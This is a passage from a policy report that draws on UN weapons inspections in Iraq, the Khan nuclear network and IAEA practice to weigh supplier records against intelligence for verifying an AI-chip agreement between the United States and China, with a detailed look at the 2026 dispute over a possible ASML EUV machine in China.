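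Purchasing records changed that view. UNSCOM's biologists had learned of a secretive Iraqi buying office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, and in December 1994 they asked a few governments about sales of biological materials to Iraq. According to the news agency JTA's summary of a New York Times investigation, Israeli intelligence supplied copies of papers on 10 tonnes of growth medium that the British firm Oxoid had sold to Iraq in the 1980s. Laboratories grow bacteria in this nutrient, and hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections.

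In January 1995 Rod Barton, an Australian inspector, showed four Iraqi generals and scientists two documents about the British sale. He later told William Broad and Judith Miller of the New York Times that the Iraqis "went ashen", and that he had been bluffing and had no other evidence (*How Iraq's Biological Weapons Program Came to Light*, 1998).

UNSCOM then compared Iraq's imports with its needs. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General* of April 1995 puts the buying office's 1988 imports of growth medium at nearly 39 tonnes. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was about a 195-year supply, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

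Iraq said the order was for hospitals and that somebody had got the quantity and packaging wrong. But the medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and hospitals normally get packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly after opening. Iraq's health ministry had also kept buying small packs through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of the same types.

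Inspectors found about 22 of the 39 tonnes of medium still in store. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. It said it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. When UNSCOM asked for proof, Iraq produced delivery documents that it later admitted it had "recreated". Without the import figure, inspectors who found the 22 tonnes could not have known that any was missing.

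On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two biological agents, but it still denied having put them into weapons. UNMOVIC's *Iraq’s Procurement Activities*, a 2007 history by the body that succeeded UNSCOM, credits supplier data with helping to force the admission.

But Iraq had other reasons to talk. UNSCOM's next *Report of the Secretary-General*, from October 1995, describes an offer by Iraq's deputy prime minister to address the biological issue if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. Iraq made a larger confession in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. It disclosed that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The import records had shown that Iraq was probably growing germs in bulk, but they contained nothing about bombs.

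### Supplier evidence or intelligence?

Accounts differ on who provided the decisive evidence. JTA credits Israeli intelligence. UNMOVIC credits a former supplier, which inspectors identified from the original packaging of materials they found in Iraq. The supplier then told them what types and quantities it had sold. Both accounts may be right, since the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* (2002) names two sellers, Oxoid and the Swiss firm Fluka Chemie, and the Israeli papers covered only about a quarter of the total.

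The Oxoid papers are hard to classify as either a supplier record or an intelligence tip. An intelligence service had obtained the private firm's sales papers and passed them to UNSCOM inspectors, who used them to question the Iraqi government and then confirmed what they showed by counting drums. The papers had the useful qualities of a supplier record, because UNSCOM could check them with the seller and show them to the Iraqis.

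### Why the tonnages differ

Published figures for the imports range from 10 to 42 tonnes, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | Oxoid's sales, according to the papers from Israel |
| 32 tonnes | Iraq's later declaration for the four main types of medium |
| 39 tonnes | The buying office's imports in 1988, according to UNSCOM |
| 42 tonnes | All imports before 1991, according to a former inspector |

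The highest figure comes from *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* (2022) by Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran UNSCOM's biological monitoring. She gives the same 22 tonnes for the stock inspectors found, so her figure leaves 20 tonnes missing, compared with UNSCOM's 17. The extra three tonnes may be purchases from 1989 and 1990, which UNSCOM mentioned in 1995 without giving a total.

After its admission, Iraq had to explain how much medium it had used to grow germs. The table shows Iraq's figures in kilograms, from UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999*, a set of reports that the Netherlands and Slovenia had circulated to the Security Council. The last column is UNSCOM's minimum estimate of how much was still missing.

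| Medium | Imported | Used for germs | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Missing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures balance to within a kilogram, but UNSCOM thought Iraq had worked backwards from a zero balance to get its figure for lost peptone. It also had reason to disbelieve the story that thieves had taken most of the lost peptone. Iraq had derived its figures for use from estimates of how much agent it had made, and few documents supported those estimates. UNSCOM called imports the "only fixed point" in the calculation, but it knew Iraq had left out at least 600 kilograms of them.

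The missing medium came to at least 2.2 tonnes, or about 7 per cent of the declared imports. UNSCOM calculated that the yeast extract alone would have been enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax spores, over three times what Iraq had declared.

President George W. Bush drew on that calculation in January 2003, when he told Congress that the UN had concluded Iraq had the means to produce over 25,000 litres of anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion, found no such stock and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The supplier data accurately showed what Iraq had bought, but it was a mistake to treat a gap in Iraq's accounts as evidence of a hidden arsenal. A government that had secretly destroyed weapons and records might be unable to explain the gap even if it wanted to.

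### Missiles with serial numbers

Supplier records worked best for Iraq's Scud missiles. Iraq declared it had imported 819, and the supplier gave UNSCOM the delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. Inspectors could then match individual missiles to firing records, those they destroyed themselves and wreckage they dug up. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of the missiles in 1991, and laboratory analysis of the remains identified engines from 83. By November 1997 UNSCOM considered 817 of the 819 accounted for.

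The same data helped inspectors deal with poor tips. UNSCOM had received many reports that other countries had also sold Scuds to Iraq, but it found no evidence of such sales and concluded that Iraq had only one supplier.

But no foreign company had serial numbers for the missiles Iraq built itself. An Iraqi inventory mentioned seven, which Iraq said it had destroyed. UNSCOM found no remains and could not verify what they were or what had happened to them, so these seven were harder to account for than the 819 missiles Iraq had imported.

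Suppliers also told inspectors about goods they had never delivered. One told UNSCOM that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax particularly suited to weapons, which Iraq flatly denied. Another potential supplier said that Iraq had ordered a sophisticated air-filtration system for a laboratory building at Al Hakam. Iraq denied this too, and said it had lost the relevant page of the building plans. A customs office would have no record of an order that a company turned down, so inspectors could learn about these attempts only from the company, an intelligence service or Iraq itself.

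Iraq did not know exactly what suppliers had told the inspectors. UNMOVIC writes that Iraq therefore often volunteered new information and named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. Supplier data can thus help inspectors learn about transactions the data do not cover, as long as the declaring state does not know which transactions are missing.

### Where the records failed

At first, governments were the main source of procurement data, but some were slow or unhelpful. In 1999, after almost eight years of work, UNSCOM was still waiting for answers from several. UNMOVIC's *Iraq’s procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) attributes some of the remaining gaps to suppliers and states that were unwilling to disclose how they had helped Iraq. More than 200 foreign suppliers had provided critical goods for the weapons programmes, and some knew what the goods were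 for.

In April 1995, a British member of Parliament asked which Western firms had supplied Iraq's biological programme. According to Hansard (1995), the official parliamentary record, the minister declined to comment in detail on what UNSCOM had told the government and said that any offences would be a matter for the courts. Companies might therefore hesitate to open their files to inspectors, since the records could be used as evidence against them.

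Even when records existed, they could be too vague to use or too expensive to search. In 1994, Iraq gave UNSCOM a handwritten list of bank letters of credit, which it said covered all purchases for its chemical weapons programme. In a report that October, quoted by Guthrie and Perry Robinson, UNSCOM called the list potentially valuable but complained that its descriptions of the goods were sometimes too general and that supplier governments were slow to confirm them. According to Hansard (1998), the British government had identified 30 licences covering growth medium from between August 1990 and September 1996, but said that looking for one further type of licence from the earlier years would cost too much.

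Iraq also tried to keep its purchases out of the records or to make the records misleading. It paid some brokers in cash. It also used false end-user certificates, including one to obtain several hundred tonnes of a key ingredient for chemical weapons. Goods went through several freight companies to a neighbouring country, where an Iraqi shipping firm collected them.

In the most awkward cases, nobody had lied to the supplier. In 1988, Iraq wanted a 5,000-litre fermenter to grow bacteria at Al Hakam, but the seller's government refused an export licence. Iraq then moved nine smaller fermenters, with a combined capacity of about 14,000 litres, from a veterinary laboratory to Al Hakam. The laboratory had bought its equipment for legitimate purposes, so the original sales records would have looked innocent.

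UN inspectors kept most supplier names secret, a policy UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, had chosen so that companies would keep giving them information. In December 2002, when Iraq submitted a new declaration of nearly 12,000 pages, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, had the names removed before ten of the Security Council's 15 members saw it. If inspectors published the names, Blix said, "they would never get another foreign supplier to give them any information".

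The five permanent members received the full text. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that, according to arms experts, companies from all five had probably sold Iraq materials for its weapons. The governments with the most reason to be embarrassed could therefore read the suppliers' names, while most elected members could not check whether the inspectors had followed up on those suppliers.

### Monitoring imports under resolution 1051

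The growth medium had arrived in 1988, but inspectors discovered the purchase only in late 1994. The Security Council wanted inspectors to learn of future imports sooner. It had asked for a monitoring system in October 1991, but the sanctions committee asked for more precise lists of goods, and one request delayed the final proposal for months. The Council approved the system in 1996 in resolution 1051.

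The resolution covered dual-use goods, such as fermenters and precision machine tools, which Iraq could lawfully buy for civilian purposes. It did not require UN permission for a sale. Instead, it worked as follows:

1. The seller's government notified the UN before a listed item was shipped.
2. Iraq sent its own notification of the same purchase.
3. A joint office of UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear plants, compared the two.
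4. Inspectors in Iraq examined the goods on arrival or at the site that was to use them, and tagged items where appropriate.
5. They compared the notifications with the declarations that Iraq had to make every six months.

UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 shipments a year, few enough for inspectors to follow up on each one. It also planned surprise checks at border crossings to look for goods that neither side had reported.

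Between 1996 and 1998, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import for banned weapons. They did find listed equipment that had bypassed the system. Iraq said it had bought the equipment on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who had imported it.

After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments continued to send notifications, while Iraq prepared its own but did not submit them. Over the next four years, Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies and used some smuggled items in a missile that UNMOVIC later declared illegal. The notifications from honest governments did not cover the shipments that most needed attention.

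Former inspectors disagree somewhat about which source of information helped most in Iraq. UNMOVIC describes procurement data as one of its major tools, while Kraatz-Wadsack thinks inspections inside the country produced more timely and accurate information than any other source. The growth-medium case suggests that both mattered. Inspectors misjudged Al Hakam in 1994 because they lacked the import figures, but those figures would have been much less useful if nobody had been able to count the drums.

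### Khan and the Dutch

The history of the Khan network begins in the Netherlands, where Khan worked from 1972 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO was a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. Khan helped translate German centrifuge designs and spent time at the enrichment plant in Almelo. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his managers. The warning hurt Veerman more than Khan, and Veerman later lost his job.

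By the autumn of 1975, the Dutch authorities were worried enough about Khan that FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December, taking knowledge of the designs and of the European companies that made the parts. Pakistan was soon buying from some of those companies. One Dutch firm, Van Doorne Transmissie, sold Pakistan thousands of hardened steel tubes. Each seller knew about its own order, and export controls did not yet cover many of the components.

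Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in the 1980s, said in 2005 that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan. He said the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975, and again in 1986, because it wanted to follow his activities. The claim remains in dispute and rests largely on Lubbers's memory of events up to 30 years earlier. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

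If Lubbers was right, the Dutch government had useful information about a future nuclear supplier and shared it with an ally that preferred to watch him. Better Dutch records would have helped inspectors only if the Netherlands had also been willing to share them with inspectors.

### The *BBC China* and the Tinner files

In the 1980s and 1990s, Khan's suppliers began selling to other countries. The network spread its work so that few participants needed to know the whole plan. SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company, made centrifuge parts destined for Libya and shipped them to Dubai. The Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the company believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Its files would have contained accurate drawings, quantities and dates, but a false end user.

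American and British intelligence were following the shipments. In October 2003, the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. At the request of the German and American governments, its owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers but missed at least one other container of parts. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. When the missed container arrived in 2004, Libya itself reported it.

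Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father and brother also worked with Khan, helped supervise production at SCOPE. He later said that he had been passing information to American intelligence. As with the Oxoid papers, evidence from a supplier reached the outside world through an intelligence service, but here it came from an insider rather than a sales file.

Swiss investigators had seized a large collection of files from the Tinners. In November 2007, the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, but it did not announce this until May 2008. It said that the files included nuclear weapon designs it wanted to keep out of the wrong hands, and that the IAEA had supervised the destruction. A Swiss parliamentary committee concluded in 2009 that the government could have protected the files without destroying so many of them. The destruction deprived prosecutors of evidence and anyone still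 trying to work out who else had bought the designs of a major source.

### What the IAEA built

The IAEA had already begun to change its methods after Iraq, where its inspectors had missed a secret nuclear programme before 1991. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their ordinary inspection arrangements. States that do so report their exports of specially designed nuclear equipment every three months, listing the item, the quantity, the export date and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can also ask the importing state to confirm these details, so it can compare two governments' records of a sale, much as UNSCOM did under resolution 1051.

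These reports would not have revealed the *BBC China* shipment. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had an Additional Protocol in force in 2003. Even if they had, somebody in Malaysia would have had to recognise the components as centrifuge parts rather than oilfield equipment. The list also leaves out most dual-use goods that a secret programme needs, such as carbon fibre and ordinary machine tools.

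After the Khan network came to light, the IAEA set up a team to analyse covert nuclear trade. The team studies invoices, shipping papers and export data for links between buyers who appear unrelated. The IAEA also asked governments to put it in touch with companies that make sensitive goods. With their government's agreement, these companies can voluntarily tell the agency about suspicious enquiries, including ones they turned down.

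A refused enquiry is useful to inspectors because the buyer will probably try elsewhere. If a German firm turns down a request for an unusual vacuum pump and a Japanese firm gets the same request a month later under another name, neither firm can see the pattern. The IAEA might see it if both firms report the requests. But reporting is voluntary, and companies with something to hide are the least likely to do it.

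The IAEA publishes little about what it learns from suppliers, partly because it promises companies confidentiality. In one public case involving procurement evidence, the IAEA reported in 2004 that Iran had changed its account of an advanced centrifuge project and now acknowledged importing magnets for it. A contractor had also asked a European middleman about buying thousands more, which was hard to reconcile with Iran's description of a small research effort. There is no public record of how often tips from companies have led inspectors to a secret site.

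### What carries over to chips

The method that worked for the Scuds suits AI chips better than growth medium because the chips, like the missiles, have individual serial numbers. But UNSCOM had only 819 missiles to trace and expected 2,000 shipments of dual-use goods a year, while Epoch AI counts over 20 million AI chips. An inspectorate would need to process most reports automatically and send people to check only a sample. China has only a few hundred immersion DUV chipmaking machines, which is closer to the numbers that inspectors handled in Iraq.

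Double notification would also suit an AI agreement. The Netherlands could report the export of a lithography machine and China could report its arrival. If only one of them filed a report, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The IAEA's experience suggests that this may be politically possible, since China and the United States both have Additional Protocols in force, in versions adapted to states with recognised nuclear arsenals.

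An inspectorate could ask chip firms about refused orders, as the IAEA does with nuclear suppliers. The quarterly reports that foundries send to Washington cover sales, so they would not show a customer who took the same suspicious design from one foundry to another. Records of refusals would have missed Sophgo's order, though, because TSMC saw no reason to refuse it until after Huawei had the dies.

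A large purchase would be much less suspicious in China than it was in Iraq. Iraq's purchases of growth medium stood out because its hospitals needed so little. China has hundreds of millions of phone users and a large cloud industry, so an order for 100,000 advanced wafers could have an ordinary explanation. Comparing purchases with civilian needs would work better for a small country that suddenly imported 50,000 accelerators.

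Iraq also depended far more on imports, which supplied about 95 per cent of the ingredients for its chemical agents. UNSCOM recommended concentrating import checks on goods that Iraq could not make itself, and it looked for "choke points" in Iraq's ability to rebuild its programmes. An inspectorate taking the same approach would focus on EUV machines and the most advanced memory. Chips that China makes with its own equipment would be more like Iraq's seven home-made missiles.

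The Security Council gave UNSCOM powers that no AI inspectorate could expect to have over a great power. Iraq had lost a war, was under sanctions and had to let inspectors go anywhere. When Iraq's figures were inconsistent, UNSCOM could demand a better explanation and search the warehouses. China or the United States would have to agree to such searches in advance, and a supplier's report would achieve little if the inspectorate could not follow it up.

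Inspectors under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also lack one of UNSCOM's advantages. Iraq disclosed more than it had to because it did not know what suppliers had told UNSCOM. The draft requires the inspectorate to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so each would know which of its purchases the inspectorate had missed.

Growing bacteria uses up growth medium, so a missing tonne was a sign that Iraq might have produced a biological agent, but training a model doesn't use up chips, so even a complete count of accelerators would give no sign that someone had trained one.

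## Is this information better than US or Chinese intelligence?

If the United States and China signed an AI agreement, each would keep watching the other with satellites, intercepted messages, informants and hackers. An inspectorate would probably get many of its tips about hidden sites from the two countries' intelligence agencies. For machines and chips that a known firm made and sold, business records are better evidence than these tips, because inspectors can check the records and show them to the accused government. Intelligence is better at finding things that somebody built to avoid the known firms.

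In 2026, Washington and ASML relied on these two kinds of evidence in a dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China.

### The American claim about an EUV machine

Bloomberg reported on 19 June that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned one of the company's EUV machines might be in China (Hawkins and Leonard, *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*). ASML has never had permission to sell EUV machines there.

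After a meeting in April, ASML began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". It listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned ones, none in China. ASML argued that customers cannot move a machine without its help, and that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity". The company also pointed out that the machines are the size of a school bus, weigh about 180 tonnes, are few in number and need constant servicing, as Gore-Langton reports. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed Lutnick's concern.

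Senior US officials, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, also accused ASML of shipping to China components that could go into an EUV machine and special equipment for transporting one. ASML denied this too. The officials refused to show proof of the shipments because the information and its sources were too sensitive, and they would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine.

In an internal note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), Dutch foreign ministry officials called the reported claims "geruchten", or rumours. A week later, answering questions from parliament, the trade minister wrote in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026) that the authorities were taking no enforcement action. He declined to say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

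ASML had received none despite repeated requests, according to *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, an early July article in The Economist. People who had heard the details of the allegation told the magazine it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

The public argument then moved to ASML's older machines. Sjoerdsma had already met Lutnick in Washington in June to discuss the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to China and tighten the limits on servicing them there (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In August, TrendForce relayed a Dutch report that Washington was preparing to demand an almost complete ban on ASML's sales to China (2026, *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing*). In October, ASML's finance chief was still arguing against the bill (Zhang, 2026,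 *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Neither government has announced a finding on the EUV claim.

### What would have settled the dispute?

Hawkins and Leonard wrote that it was unclear what information from ASML could have satisfied Washington. This is partly because the public accounts mix several claims that each need different evidence.

| Claim | Who would have the best evidence | What would settle it |
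|---|---|---|
| A complete ASML machine is in China | ASML and the customers that bought its EUV machines | Finding every machine, or its remains, somewhere else |
| ASML shipped EUV transport equipment or parts to China | ASML and Dutch customs | The export papers for the shipments that US officials have in mind |
| Parts reached China through other firms | ASML's suppliers, dealers and several customs services | One traced part would prove it, but nothing could fully rule it out |
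| China has built an EUV machine of its own | Intelligence agencies and people who worked on it | An inspection in China |

ASML's records are strongest on the location of complete machines. The company told US officials that it knew exactly where all 340 machines it had produced were, according to The Economist. An inspectorate could have asked for the serial numbers and had each customer confirm its own. It would have needed to check every machine, because if one were missing, a random sample of 34 would have only a one-in-ten chance of including it. That would be a lot of work, but the machines are in a fairly small number of plants.

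Inspectors should start with the 26 decommissioned machines, because ASML's automatic alerts depend on a connection that a retired machine presumably no longer has. They would want to see each machine in storage, or proof that it was scrapped, and they would ask where the valuable parts went. Zeiss's delivery figures could help confirm that there was no 341st machine.

ASML's denial about parts is narrow. The company told Reuters that it had never sent China any parts or equipment "specially designed" for EUV machines. That would still be true if one of its suppliers had sold such a part to China directly, if a dealer had resold one, or if ASML had sent parts that also fit other machines. Some experts told The Economist that EUV-related components could have reached China through suppliers or other third parties.

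Washington could have made its accusation easier to check, without naming its source, by giving the month of a shipment, the type of goods and the port. Those details might have been enough for Dutch customs to find the export declaration. Sjoerdsma said in June that customs could investigate such matters, although the government had not started anything in response to the American claims. But if only a few people in China knew about the shipment, even those details might have exposed an informant.

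A rough location for the supposed machine would also have been useful. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Hawkins and Leonard that making advanced chips with it would probably require sophisticated tools from other foreign firms, which also face restrictions. Inspectors could have asked Tokyo Electron and Lasertec whether they had supplied anything to the same site. If neither had, Chinese engineers might still have been studying the machine there, but it probably would not have been making chips in quantity.

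### Access to hidden activity

Supplier records can miss EUV machines that China builds itself. The Economist recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had not yet made working chips. It would have no ASML serial number, service history or Dutch export licence, so an outsider could learn of it only from someone who knew about the project or from intercepted messages.

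This prototype could explain the 2026 dispute. An informant who saw an EUV machine in China would not necessarily know who had built it. The informant could have been truthful and ASML's list complete, while officials in Washington drew the wrong conclusion.

Intelligence analysts can also infer that a machine is present from chips they believe it made. Wakasugi suggested that the American concerns might reflect China's progress in making better chips with older equipment. In that case the analysts would be right that the chips had improved, but multi-patterning on DUV machines would explain the improvement without any smuggling. A teardown could test this, since a chip's finest features often show how a plant printed them.

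Suppliers may also fail to recognise evidence of a violation in their own files. In a written reply to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) said that suppliers cannot judge for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker should be subject to export controls. An intelligence agency may know that a customer works for the army, while the supplier knows only that the customer has ordered spare parts, so each needs the other's information to recognise the violation.

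### Checking the evidence and showing it to the accused

Inspectors can check a sales record against bank records, customs records and the machine itself. If they are given only the conclusion of an intelligence report, they have no comparable way to check it and would have to judge it by the agency's past accuracy.

Intelligence is hard to use against an accused state when inspectors can't reveal the evidence behind it. If they told China only that a trusted government had seen a secret machine, China could deny it without having to explain anything. If they showed China a shipping paper with a date and a weight, it would have to give a specific answer. UNSCOM used the papers on Iraq's growth medium in this way, even though an intelligence service had supplied them.

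Some intelligence is easy to share. A government can release a satellite photograph at reduced quality, and an inspectorate can buy its own pictures from a commercial operator. An intercepted telephone call is much harder to share because the accused government may respond by changing its phones or arresting someone. Agencies therefore tend to withhold the most convincing evidence about the inside of a building. Sharing business records can expose trade secrets, but it does not usually put anyone's life at risk.

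### Who has a motive to mislead?

ASML would have had little reason to smuggle an EUV machine. The Next Web argues that it would be close to corporate suicide for ASML to risk its export licence to supply one Chinese customer. But ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and the case for the MATCH Act would be stronger if somebody else were found to have moved a machine or its parts there. ASML therefore has a motive not to look very hard for other people's violations.

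The US government had other aims too. The officials who accused ASML also complained about its earlier, legal sales of DUV machines and its support for a Chinese chip firm, SwaySure. Joe Popolo, the US ambassador to the Netherlands, suggested that a favourable trade deal with the European Union would "take some pressure off" the bill. Some European officials and executives told The Economist they feared that Washington was trying to push ASML to move more business to America. These other aims give an inspectorate a good reason to ask for the evidence behind the EUV claim, though they don't make the claim false.

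A Chinese agency would have similar motives when reporting on the United States. It might exaggerate a suspicion about an American data centre to gain something in trade talks, or withhold a reliable tip to protect an informant.

One advantage of ASML's business records is that staff logged most installations and repairs to run the business, long before anyone accused the company of anything. The document that ASML circulated in Washington lacks this advantage because the company wrote it to defend itself. Inspectors should ask for the original logs and delivery papers, because falsifying those across several firms would be much harder than falsifying a summary.

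### Which is faster?

ASML says it would notice almost immediately if a connected EUV machine went offline. The other supplier records described so far are slower. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a declaration could be up to 90 days old, and TSMC supplied Sophgo for a long time before anyone linked the dies to Huawei. An intelligence agency may learn of a purchase before the goods leave port, as American and British agencies did with the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*.

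But an agency that learns something quickly may take a long time to release it, if it ever does. Almost three months after the April meeting, ASML was still waiting for evidence.

Checking a site in China can be slow, whatever the source of the suspicion. According to a summary by IBS Electronics, an American components company, US lawmakers complained in a letter that visits to check the end use of exported equipment need advance notice and coordination with the Chinese authorities. That notice would give a plant time to move a suspicious server, though moving a 180-tonne machine would be harder.

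### How much does a second source add?

An inspectorate would have more confidence in a tip if two sources agreed. How much more depends on whether they learned about it separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected sites hide a forbidden machine. An intelligence agency reports 80 of those 100, but also wrongly reports 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 sites it names, 80 have a machine, so its reports are right 47 per cent of the time.

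Now suppose a second source is just as accurate and has its own information. It will confirm 64 of the 80 correct reports (80 per cent) and 9 of the 90 false ones (10 per cent). The two sources agree on 73 sites and are right about 64 of them, or 88 per cent. The same calculation in odds is:

new odds = old odds × (share of guilty sites reported ÷ share of innocent sites reported)

Each independent report multiplies the odds by eight (80 ÷ 10). The odds start at 1 to 9, then rise to 8 to 9 after one report and 64 to 9 after two.

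If the second source only repeats the first, it will name the same 170 sites, and the inspectors will learn nothing new. The table also shows two intermediate cases, in which the second source sometimes repeats the first and otherwise makes its own judgement.

| How often the second source repeats the first | Guilty sites both name | Innocent sites both name | Chance that a shared report is right |
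|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| One time in ten | 66 | 17 | 79% |
| Half the time | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Always | 80 | 90 | 47% |

If the second source copies the first even one time in ten, the number of innocent sites that both name almost doubles.

### Are Dutch and Taiwanese sources independent of Washington?

Within hours of Bloomberg's report, other outlets were repeating its EUV claim. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), for example, relied on Bloomberg for its account of the allegation. The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. Bloomberg reported a concern that a machine "may have made its way" to China. Four days later, a Dutch member of parliament submitted questions about a report that the United States was accusing ASML of selling EUV technology to China.

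The same thing can happen among governments, where it is harder to notice. Several officials spoke to Bloomberg, but they may all have read one intelligence report. If Washington passed that report to The Hague and a Dutch agency then warned an inspectorate, the inspectorate might think that two countries had independently reached the same finding.

The Netherlands is a NATO ally whose intelligence services have worked closely with American ones for decades. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the two governments regularly exchange information about export controls, but that Dutch authorities base enforcement on objective facts and their own assessment of the risk. But in October 2025, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had grown more careful about what they share with Washington.

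Taiwan depends more heavily on the United States, its main weapons supplier, which also shares intelligence with it about China's armed forces. TSMC also has to report to the US government under the American due-diligence rule, and it notified the US Commerce Department when it learned of the Huawei die. A Taiwanese warning about a Chinese chip company could therefore be based on American information, and an American warning could be based on what TSMC reported.

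Original business records are more independent than the governments that might forward them, because a delivery note written in 2023 can't have been influenced by an accusation made in 2026. But if Dutch officials searched ASML's files only for companies on an American list, Washington would still have influenced which notes the inspectorate saw. Records that arrive routinely and cover every customer largely avoid this problem.

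When a government sends a tip, an inspectorate could also ask that government when it first learned of the matter and whether the information came from another country's agency. The government could answer the second question yes or no without identifying a person. It might lie or not know, so inspectors should count two allied agencies as one source until they have a reason to do otherwise.

### Using records to test an accusation

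Supplier records could also protect a country from a false accusation. In the example, the agency named 170 sites, 80 of them correctly. Suppose the forbidden machines are all ASML's, and that ASML's records would reveal 95 per cent of them and never show a machine that is not there. The records would then show nothing at 94 of the sites, and only 4 of those would have a machine. If the records show nothing at a site, the agency is therefore probably wrong about it, because the chance that the site has a machine falls from 47 per cent to about 4 per cent.

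If the machines were mostly Chinese-made and ASML's records would reveal only 10 per cent of them, the lack of a record would be very weak evidence that a site had no machine. Of the 162 sites without a record, 72, or 44 per cent, would have one. ASML's inventory is therefore useful for checking a claim that one of its own EUV machines is in China, but not much help in checking whether China has an EUV machine from any maker.

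Weapons inspectors have refuted an accusation with genuine records before. In February 2003, the United States gave the IAEA copies of documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The IAEA compared them with authentic letters from Niger's government and told the Security Council in March that the documents were not genuine. It could make this comparison only because it had the documents themselves. The invasion of Iraq still began less than two weeks later.

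In the ASML dispute, the accused company opened some of its records while the accuser kept its evidence secret. An inspectorate could reduce that imbalance by announcing a suspicion only after the accusing government had given it at least one detail it could check, such as a site, a date or a part number. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had aired suspicions about EUV machines in China before, also without producing evidence. An inspectorate that kept a record of such claims and their outcomes could better judge how much weight to give the next one.

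The same records could defend the United States. If China claimed that an American company was running an undeclared plant with EUV machines, ASML's list would be strong evidence either way. A claim that an American agency had hidden 50,000 accelerators would be much harder to refute, because production records could easily be wrong by that many.

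## How could firms report without exposing their customers' secrets?

The original logs and sales papers that make supplier evidence easy to check also contain firms' secrets. A foundry that gave an inspectorate its whole order book would reveal its customers' plans as well as its own. But an inspectorate needs only part of what the firms know, and would have no use for some of their most valuable secrets.

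| Information | Who a leak would hurt | Would inspectors need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names and order volumes | The customer, whose rivals could see how much it plans to sell | Yes, for AI chips |
| Yields | The foundry, whose customers could press for lower prices | Yes, to within a few points |
| Future products | The customer, whose rivals could respond early | Rarely, since past orders are usually enough |
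| Process settings | The foundry, whose methods a competitor could copy | No |
| Machine locations | The chipmaker, whose rivals could estimate its capacity | Yes |

Process settings are valuable even to a company that already works inside the plant. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) describes how Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron and asked former colleagues for details of the etching equipment in TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help the unit win more orders from TSMC. The court fined the unit NT$150 million, or almost $5 million. An inspectorate would need people who understand such equipment, and many of them would have worked for one of these firms or might join one later.

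### Contracts and trade-secret law

Chip firms promise their customers confidentiality by contract. When the US government asked TSMC for data in 2021, a TSMC director told Taiwan's parliament that such agreements prevented the company from disclosing sensitive details (Taipei Times, 2021). A firm that volunteered customer records to an inspectorate could be sued, so it would want a law requiring the disclosure.

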